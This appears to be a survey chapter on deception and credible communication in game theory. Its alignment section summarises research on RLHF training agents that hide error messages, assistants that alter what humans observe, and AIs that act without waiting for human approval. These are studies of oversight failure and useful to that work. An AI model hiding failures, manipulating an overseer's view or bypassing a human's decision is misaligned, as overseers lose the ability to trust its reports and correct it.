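The driver in these examples knows what the scout wants, but a listener often doesn't know whether a speaker intends to keep its word. This uncertainty matters in a stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose between a joint project and a safe option. Each player gets 4 if both join the project, but a player that joins alone gets 0. The safe option gives a player 3 whatever the other does. If a partner joins with probability $p$, joining is worth $4p$ on average, so it beats the safe option only if $p > 3/4$.

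Honest partners intend to try 60% of the time and announce their intentions truthfully. Liars always promise to try and never do. If a share $\lambda$ of partners are liars, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tries} \mid \text{promises}) = \frac{0.6(1-\lambda)}{0.6(1-\lambda)+\lambda}.$$

This is at least $3/4$ only if $\lambda \le 1/6$. At $\lambda = 1/6$, a group of 60 partners has 10 liars and 50 honest partners. Thirty of the honest partners and all 10 liars promise to try, so 30 of the 40 promises are good.

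Acting on promises earns an average payoff of $3.6(1-\lambda)$, which falls from 3.6 without liars to 3 at the limit, no more than the safe option earns. With 20% liars, about 71% of promises are still true, but the listener does better to ignore them all, so even honest partners lose the joint project.

A promise is worth acting on only if the share of liars among speakers is low enough, and that limit depends heavily on the payoffs. If the safe option yields 2, the limit is 37.5%. If it yields 3.5, the limit is about 8%.

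The example takes the partners' honesty as given. The safe option yields 3 whatever the partner does, so a liar gains nothing from being believed and must have some other goal, such as sabotage. If the safe option yielded slightly more when the partner tried alone, selfish players who planned to play safe would also promise to try. Researchers have tested whether people and language models keep their promises under such conditions.

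### What makes a message credible

A message is more credible if it is harder for liars to send than for honest speakers. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea of costly signalling in the 1970s, using education as the example. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1. A unit of schooling costs a productive worker 0.5 and any other worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while any other worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Schooling therefore separates the two groups even if it teaches them nothing. If 1.5 units cost everyone 0.75, all workers would get the schooling and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

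In the stag hunt, a partner that promises to try could put down a deposit and forfeit it if it doesn't try. An honest partner loses nothing, but the deposit works only if somebody can observe whether the partner tried. Speakers don't always need such devices. In an experiment with people, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that senders preferred free messages and began to burn money to support their claims only when interests diverged more.

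Evidence can make trust unnecessary. Suppose a seller can withhold a quality certificate but can't forge one, and grades run from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 will show it. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 is better off showing its certificate too, and so on down to the lowest grade. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981. It assumes buyers know that the seller has a certificate. If some sellers have none, a seller with a bad grade can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Similarly, an AI agent can deceive others more easily by staying silent when they don't know what it has seen.

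Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable evidence, where lying is impossible, as two ends of a range. In between, speakers can lie, but doing so lowers their utility.

Reputation can deter lying when the speaker will need the listener's trust again. But it can also make honest speakers less truthful. Suppose hostile scouts always report that the bridge is closed. An honest scout that finds the bridge closed may report it open, because the driver would otherwise suspect the scout of being hostile and distrust it on more important trips.

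### Choosing what to reveal in advance

A cheap-talk sender chooses its message after learning the facts. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow study a sender that commits beforehand to an investigation and must report the result in full. In their example, a prosecutor always wants a conviction and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without more evidence the judge acquits.

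With cheap talk, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore this. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

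The prosecutor neither lies nor hides a result, and the judge's beliefs are correct given the evidence. But the investigation doesn't help the judge get more verdicts right. The judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so 70 verdicts are correct, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. Whether commitment leads to openness depends on the sender's goals. The cautious scout would use it to report the exact delay, whereas the prosecutor uses it to keep the evidence imprecise.

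### Agreeing on what a speaker said

A group that has to act together faces a further problem, because a liar can tell different members different things. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, any of whom may be traitors, as may the commander. They want a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
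- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, no procedure works if the messages are unsigned. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack to meet the second condition. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so it must attack again. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must obey its order to retreat, even though Lieutenant 1 reports an order to attack, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

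The result extends to larger groups. If a procedure let $3m$ generals cope with $m$ traitors, three generals could each simulate $m$ of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group with $m$ traitors therefore needs at least $3m+1$ members.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other lieutenants each have two correct versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. For more traitors, Lamport and colleagues repeat this relaying in layers, and the number of messages rises quickly, from 9 for four generals and one traitor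 to 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

Signatures remove the one-third limit if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. A traitorous lieutenant can no longer invent an order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see the contradiction and follow a rule agreed in advance, such as to retreat. This works for any number of traitors, as long as the loyal generals can reach one another without relying on traitors to relay messages.

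A signature proves only who sent a message, so a traitorous commander can still sign a single disastrous order that every loyal lieutenant will obey. The one-third limit differs from the one-sixth limit in the stag hunt because it comes from requiring success against anything the traitors might do. It therefore doesn't depend on payoffs or on how often the traitors actually lie.

### Mafia as a mathematical model

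In the party game Mafia, a hidden minority knows its own members and everyone else knows only their own role. Each day the players vote to eliminate someone, whose role then becomes public. Each night the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia before it eliminates them. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) work out in *Mafia* how large the mafia must be to have a reasonable chance of winning.

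In the game Mafia, citizens with no further source of information can do no better than vote out a random player. To keep the choice random, all the players announce a number simultaneously, and the sum determines who is voted out. Discussion doesn't help, because mafia members can follow any strategy the citizens adopt and pass as citizens until they have a majority. Rational agents who imitate always-defectors in a large anonymous group also exploit the lack of evidence to tell the two types apart.

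A daily vote removes a mafia member with probability $M/R$, where $M$ is the number of mafia members and $R$ is the total number of players. The mafia therefore shrinks by a fraction $1/R$ per round on average, while the whole group loses two players per round, a fraction $2/R$. Because the group shrinks about twice as fast in proportion, $M$ stays roughly proportional to the square root of $R$. A mafia of 100 among 10,000 players will have about 10 members when 100 players remain, so its share rises from 1% to 10%.

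Braverman and colleagues prove that in a game of $R$ players, the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the mafia's size is of the order of $\sqrt{R}$. A mafia many times larger almost always wins. In their simulations the odds were even at about $0.64\sqrt{R}$, which is 64 players in 10,000. Small groups are also vulnerable, since a single mafia member among seven players survives three random votes, and so wins, with probability $\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{3}$, or about 46%.

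The square root arises because citizens act in only half of the rounds. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if citizens act in a fraction $\alpha$ of the rounds, an evenly matched mafia has size on the order of $R^{\alpha}$. A follow-up, *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008), proves a conjecture of this kind.

If one citizen is a detective, who secretly learns one player's role each night, the mafia needs a fixed share of the population to keep a reasonable chance of winning. A mafia of 10,000 in a million players would almost certainly win without a detective, but with one the citizens have a real chance.

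The detective helps most by identifying other citizens, because it probably won't live long enough to find most of the mafia. It collects names secretly, sends an encrypted list of confirmed citizens to everyone on it, and then asks to be eliminated. Its death reveals its role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list can then coordinate their votes in secret, much as the mafia does at night. To discourage impostors, the group eliminates everyone who claims to be the detective.

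This strategy requires private messages and an anonymous vote. Without them, the detective can wait until it has identified more than half of the surviving players as citizens and then publish the list. That also gives the citizens a chance against a sufficiently small mafia, but the mafia may eliminate the detective first. In this version, even a mafia of order $\sqrt{R}$ has some chance of winning.

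### Computing the best strategy for the majority

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang et al., 2023) gives a general definition of optimal play for games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The uninformed majority chooses its joint strategy first, and the adversaries know that strategy and respond as well as they can. This order is pessimistic for the majority, but the problem would be trivial if the adversaries had to commit first, because the majority could then agree on a password that the adversaries didn't know and identify them immediately.

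The definition leads to an efficient algorithm when the number of players is fixed, they can talk in private, and the adversaries are a coordinated minority. The algorithm is based on an imaginary trusted mediator. Loyal players tell the mediator everything they know and follow its recommendations. Adversaries can lie to it, but only with stories that a loyal player could have told, since any other story would expose them. This reduces the problem to a two-player game between the mediator and the team of adversaries, which is solvable in polynomial time.

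Cryptographic methods then let the players do the mediator's job themselves, provided that more than half are loyal. Byzantine agreement with unsigned messages needs more than two-thirds to be loyal, but here the players also have a public channel, on which a traitor can't tell different players different things. Carminati and colleagues show that finding the best strategy is computationally hard in most other cases, including many where the players can't talk privately.

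They used the method to solve complete five- and six-player versions of Avalon, a tabletop game in which hidden saboteurs try to make a team's missions fail. The games have more than $10^{56}$ distinct situations in which a player may have to choose. The optimal strategies likely involve cryptographic protocols that look nothing like conversation, so language models that play such games by arguing in plain English are probably far from optimal.

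## Alignment in theory when the overseer sees only part of what happens

A human who trains or supervises an AI agent also sees only part of what it does. She may have only a log file or a finished product from which to judge whether the agent did what she wanted. Unlike the listeners in the previous section, she can retrain the agent or switch it off, so her mistakes affect what it does next.

### Training on what the evaluator sees

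Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers from their choices how much they value each output, and further training steers the model towards outputs with high inferred values. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse what happens when these people see only part of what the model did in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

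In their model, the agent passes through a sequence of states $s$ with a true value $G(s)$ to the evaluator. If she saw everything, she would prefer $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G(s)-G(s'))}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With enough comparisons, the algorithm could work out $G$ up to a constant, which is all it needs to find the best policy.

But when the evaluator sees only some observations, she forms a belief about which state sequences could have produced them and judges by the average value under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for this belief and treats her choices as judgments of the states themselves. It therefore learns $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, the value that $s$ appears to have, and training maximises average apparent value instead of average true value.

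Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here a truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more on average, and it looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the policy makes her underestimate its results by less on average, but its true value is lower.

They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, then whenever training prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two failures. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The suboptimal policy looks better than the optimal one but is worse, so it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

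This argument holds even if the agent neither represents the evaluator's beliefs nor plans to mislead her. Training reinforces whatever looks good to her, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without meeting Shi and colleagues' criteria for strategic deception.

### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then choose to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a failure then subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

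The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. If she considers these equally likely, she values the log at −2. An honest report of failure is worth −4, so the agent looks better to her when it hides a failure than when it reports one.

The table gives the average value of each policy in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion (the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows no output) is 50%. In the second, the chance of success is 10% and her suspicion is 90%.

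| After installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy logs errors, but training selects the one that hides them, which is called deceptive inflation. If the overseer's suspicion were above 5/6, training would select the policy that logs errors.

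More suspicion doesn't always help, though. In the second case the agent should stop, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But stopping produces a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator takes as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation and reports the likely failure just to show that it has nothing to hide, a behavior called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is positive but below one third, stopping is the best policy, yet standard RLHF never selects it, however suspicious the evaluator is. This is because stopping always produces the silent log, while attempting the installation with errors hidden produces it only when the installation fails.

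### What a better model of the evaluator repairs

If the algorithm were given the evaluator's beliefs, it could search for values that explain her choices given what she saw. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated evaluators on four versions of their small examples. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while the corrected method produced the optimal one in three.

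The exception was the first case in the table, where the corrected method still hid errors. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. If she considers them equally likely, her choices are consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An algorithm that settles on the second pair will hide errors, and more comparisons of the same kind can't show which pair is right. In general, the algorithm can't rule out any change to the values that leaves the average unchanged for everything the evaluator might see.

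In some problems no such ambiguity remains, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ between people. It may be easier to show evaluators more, for example by including some expensive evaluations in which they see everything, or by training a critic to point out flaws.

The failures also depend on what the evaluator knows about the agent. If she knew the exact policy, including whether it hides errors, and reasoned perfectly, she would judge each policy correctly on average, even without seeing any output. Real evaluators don't know the policy, because it is still changing and nobody can determine it by inspecting the model. The assumption about her rationality matters less. The noise in her choices averages out over many comparisons, and Lang and colleagues consider their model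 of her optimistic. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, whereas a real agent may act on false beliefs about its grader.

### An assistant that shares the human's goal

RLHF goes wrong here because it gives the agent the wrong objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an assistant would still hide information if it had the right objective. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. With partial observability, an assistance game is the shared-reward case of the stochastic game defined at the start, so the best joint plan can be extremely hard to compute.

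Shared goals do remove the incentive to hide errors in a similar CUDA example. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run it, and she gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works and gets 0.5 on average, so an assistant that shares her goals turns logging on.

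Even so, the assistant may sometimes do better by interfering with what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. They find three reasons to take such actions.

The assistant may interfere with what the human sees in order to convey what it knows. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, and the human can then choose well even if she assumes the shortened list is complete. The assistant would not need to interfere if it could tell her which versions are compatible, or, more generally, if it could send her everything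 it knows without penalty or misunderstanding.

The assistant may also alter what the user sees to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around CPUs or graphics cards, but only slightly about the brand of processor. The assistant will later have to choose between a CPU machine and a graphics machine for her. Her current choice would reveal only which brand she prefers, so the assistant makes one of the computers look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. If she believes it is one, this is strategic deception as defined earlier, even though the assistant is trying to help her.

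The assistant could also compensate for her mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page would show her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would show only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when less is at stake, following the same formula as Lang and colleagues' evaluator. The summary leads her to expect a difference of 4, so with $\beta = 1$ she picks the better setting 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, she picks correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7, but only 73% of the time when it is 1. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant shows her the summary.

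This third reason depends entirely on how people make mistakes. The calculation doesn't include the manual's length, though Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that the manual is longer and easier to misread. The summary helps only because it stops the human from learning that the stakes are low. A human who never made mistakes would get 4 with either the manual or the summary.

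In another simulation, a human chose among five products. She and the assistant each saw different qualities of a product, and the assistant could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the average reward. The more it knew that she didn't, the more it gained from hiding products, up to a limit, because hiding a product also stopped her from using what she knew about it. When her choices were close to random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

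### When the human knows the assistant's policy

A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible CUDA versions learns more from the shortened list about which versions will work than she would from the full list, though she learns less about which ones are available. The shortened list is therefore consistent with a basic result of decision theory, that a rational person can't be worse off for having more free information. The two appear to conflict only if one looks at a single action instead of the assistant's whole policy.

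Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference at the level of policies. A policy interferes if the assistant could have behaved differently at some step, with the same effects and rewards, while giving a human who knows its policy strictly more information. They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies without interference. In outline, if an optimal assistant withholds information, the proof replaces its policy with a more informative one. The human can then add the missing noise herself and act exactly as before, so the new pair is also optimal.

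The theorem allows for optimal pairs that involve interference, and the human's half of an interference-free pair may be unrealistic. In the example with the two computers, an honest assistant could still learn what it needs if the human picked the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics machines" and the second to mean the opposite. They would have to agree on this code, and she would have to ignore which of the two machines she likes better. If she picks her favourite, the assistant can achieve the best result only by interfering.

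Common knowledge matters even more here than in RLHF. A human who knows the assistant's policy, or has well-calibrated beliefs about it, can form accurate beliefs about the world despite the interference. Without this, the human can't tell whether a helpful assistant has removed the incompatible versions from a list or a hostile one has removed the good versions. So evidence that an agent suppressed information doesn't by itself show that its goals conflict with the human's.

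### Switching off a better-informed AI

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how uncertainty about what a human wants can make an AI corrigible. The AI can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to the human, and only she knows which. Acting is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average, because she will allow the action only when it is worth 3. If she is rational and knows everything relevant, the AI never gains by bypassing her.

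Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that she knows everything the AI knows. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows which type of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

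| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for the human's decision, she should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair gets the highest possible average, 7/4, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. So the best joint plan has the AI sometimes act without asking the human, even though it shares her payoff and she is perfectly rational.

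If she knew everything the AI knew, the AI could always wait without loss. One might therefore expect it to wait more often as she learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that this isn't always so. In a second example, code of type A or type B runs on one of three versions, with all combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
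| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the human can't tell version 1.0 from 1.1. The AI does best to ask before running either type of code, and she approves only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Now suppose she learns the full version number. If the AI still always asked, she would approve on version 1.1 as well, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. Asking about type A code would then yield less than before, a total of 1 over the three versions, while running it without asking yields 2. The AI therefore asks only about type B code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

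Giving the AI less information or letting it send more messages can also make it wait less often. In one construction, allowing a single extra message changes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication never lowers the average payoff of the best joint plan, so the human gains in these examples even as she loses control. Whether this loss of control is a problem depends on how well the payoff captures what she cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may leave out some of her preferences, in which case an AI that bypasses her to raise it could do harm.

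The model assumes that the human is rational, that the AI loses nothing by asking her, that the game lasts one round and that both sides know its rules. The results about waiting still hold if she ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals about its information. In that case, though, giving her more information can lower the payoff, which could give a helpful AI a reason to withhold information from her. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice.

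### Two agents and one off switch

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that agents which would each wait for human approval alone may refuse to wait when they act together. The human in their model sees the true payoffs but makes mistakes. She allows an action worth $u$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-u/\tau})$, where a higher $\tau$ means more mistakes. A single agent whose belief about $u$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

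$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

An agent that is confident enough about the action, in either direction, would rather not risk her making a mistake.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a manager can stop either campaign if its agent waits. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1 for both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. With $\tau = 1$, the agents expect these payoffs (the first agent's is listed first):

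| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone. It prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48) if the other switches off. But if the second agent waits, the first prefers to act, and the second then prefers to act too. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to launch their campaigns without asking. An agent that waits risks having the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. By acting, it at least takes some of the budget away from that campaign.

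Agrawal and colleagues derive a simple test for whether an agent will wait when the other acts. The test applies the single-agent condition to the agent's contribution, meaning what its action adds to the result. The first agent's contribution is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2 - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. If its beliefs about the two campaigns are independent, this contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is well above the limit of 0.16, so the agent acts. Sharing the budget reduces the agent's uncertainty about its contribution much more than it reduces the expected gain.

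If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, what one agent adds doesn't depend on whether the other acts. The group is then corrigible exactly when each agent is corrigible alone, however many agents there are. This guarantee fails easily when the values don't simply add up. Suppose $\tau = 1$, both agents believe that each action's value has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1, and taking both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. Alone, each agent waits because its mean is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent acts, its own contribution has a mean of 0.55, so it acts too. These agents, like the advertising agents, were already close to the limit. With a mean of 0.2, an agent would still be willing to wait despite the same bonus.

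The result depends on human error. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would be at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the agents believed and however their actions combined, because she would always choose the best remaining option. In Garber and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the human is rational and the trouble comes from what she can't see. Human error can also make an agent more willing to ask. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each let a human choose for them. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them becomes more inclined to ask as the human becomes less rational.

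Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agents know each other's beliefs. In the advertising example, each agent knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns, and neither changes its mind. Rational agents with the same prior beliefs could not knowingly disagree like this, so these agents must have had different ones, perhaps because of their training. But the example with the bonus works even when the agents agree about everything.

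The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, which may matter a lot when a group has more than one equilibrium. Another version of the paper illustrates this with the cyber-defence systems of two rival nations, in a game outside the main model. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system does better by waiting only if it thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to wait. According to Agrawal and colleagues, developers who make conservative assumptions about their adversary could therefore end up in the worse equilibrium, even though each system would wait if it were alone.

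Other researchers have extended the single-agent game. Agrawal and colleagues report that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study how the cost of communicating with a human of limited rationality affects an AI's willingness to defer, and that Overman and Bayati extend the game to several steps. Another proposal guarantees corrigibility over several steps under partial observability by strictly ranking the agent's objectives. The agent pursues a lower-ranked objective only where the higher-ranked ones leave it a choice.

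## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have people play these games to find out which of the many possible equilibria real players reach. The participants are usually students, who sit at separate computers and play anonymously for points they later exchange for cash.

No experiment can last forever, so after each round the computer ends the game with a fixed probability. If the game continues with probability 0.9, it lasts ten rounds on average, but players always have a 90% chance of another round in which a partner could retaliate. The probability of continuing serves as the discount factor. When a game ends, the players start again with new partners, which gives them a chance to learn. Because the experimenters also choose the amount of noise and tell everyone about it, they can calculate the equilibria of the exact game people played.

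### A noisier public signal

In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), 240 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player 15. After each round, both players saw the same randomly noisy number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The amount of noise differed between sessions. Players learned their earnings only at the end of a game, so they couldn't use them to infer a partner's moves.

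There were also two control conditions. Players saw no signal in one, and in the other they saw every move but met a new partner each round. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is constant mutual defection and 1 is constant mutual cooperation. The predicted maximum is for equilibria in which both players use the same strategy and react only to the public signal.

| Condition | Predicted maximum | Actual average |
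|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.85 |
| Noise with standard deviation 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Noise with standard deviation 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Noise with standard deviation 14.1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| New partner each round | 0 | 0.42 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |

Each increase in noise lowered earnings, as the theory predicts, but by much less than predicted. People earned less than the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and more than it when the signal was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that random slips could explain both results, since a slip lowers earnings when players are supposed to cooperate and raises them when they are supposed to defect. The results also depend on the payoffs, which in this experiment encouraged cooperation. In an earlier experiment with different payoffs, cooperation between one-time partners fell to about 5%.

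Cooperation began at about the same level in all six conditions, but the levels had diverged by the third game as players gained experience. In the last game, 85% of players cooperated in the first round in the conditions where theory allows cooperation, compared with 41% in those where it doesn't.

Most players' behaviour fitted a simple rule of cooperating if the last number was above some cut-off and defecting otherwise. This rule is far more forgiving than grim trigger, because a single number above the cut-off restores cooperation.

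### The benefit of the doubt

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which noise changed the moves themselves. In each round, 384 participants chose whether to pay 2 points to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell a partner's accidental defection from a deliberate one.

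In the last four games of each session, people cooperated in 32% of rounds when the benefit was 3, which makes constant defection the only equilibrium. With larger benefits, which make cooperation possible in equilibrium, they cooperated in between 49% and 61% of rounds.

Further sessions with a benefit of 8 varied the error rate:

| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
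|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small chance of error did not reduce cooperation, apparently because people became slower to punish. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an accident. Players who gave away more money in a separate task were no more lenient than others, so kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency.

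Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 candidate strategies and estimated which mixture of them, allowing for occasional mistakes, best explained the players' choices. One common strategy was "tit for two tats", which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. With a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8, this strategy would have earned an average of 29.7 points per game against the players in the experiment, while constant defection would have earned 21.0. Yet an estimated 23% of players always defected. They may never have learned that they could earn more by cooperating, because many of them hardly ever tried it.

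Leniency can also invite exploitation. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers the punishment in tit for two tats, except by accident. Some participants described a more deceptive plan to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping that their partner would blame the errors. The estimated share of players who did this never exceeded 2% and could not be distinguished from zero. The method can miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players use, so this deception was rare but not necessarily absent. The best exploitative strategy that the researchers tried would have earned only 0.2% more than tit for two tats when the benefit was 8, but 5.6% more than the best cooperative strategy when the benefit was 4.

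FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

### When each player sees a different signal

In theory, cooperation is hardest under private monitoring, where each player alone sees an imperfect signal of the other's move. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) kept average payoffs fixed and varied only what 206 participants could see. In one condition, participants saw each other's moves. In the other two, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and either both players saw it (public monitoring) or only the other player did (private monitoring).

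| Last four games of each session | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |

People cooperated about as often with private signals as with perfect information. The difference between public and private monitoring over all rounds was not statistically significant, but each condition had only four sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

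The signal affected people's next move most under perfect monitoring, where the simplest theory predicts it should matter least. If people had used strategies that make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as that theory suggests, cooperation should have been 29 percentage points higher after a good signal than after a bad one under perfect monitoring, and 37 points higher under noisy monitoring, whether public or private. The actual differences were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 under public and 30 under private.

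The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring was to keep a running score. A player adds 1 for each good signal and subtracts 1 for each bad one, keeping the score between −2 and 2, and cooperates unless the score is negative. This resembles the theorists' idea of judging a partner on a block of rounds, but is much cruder. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

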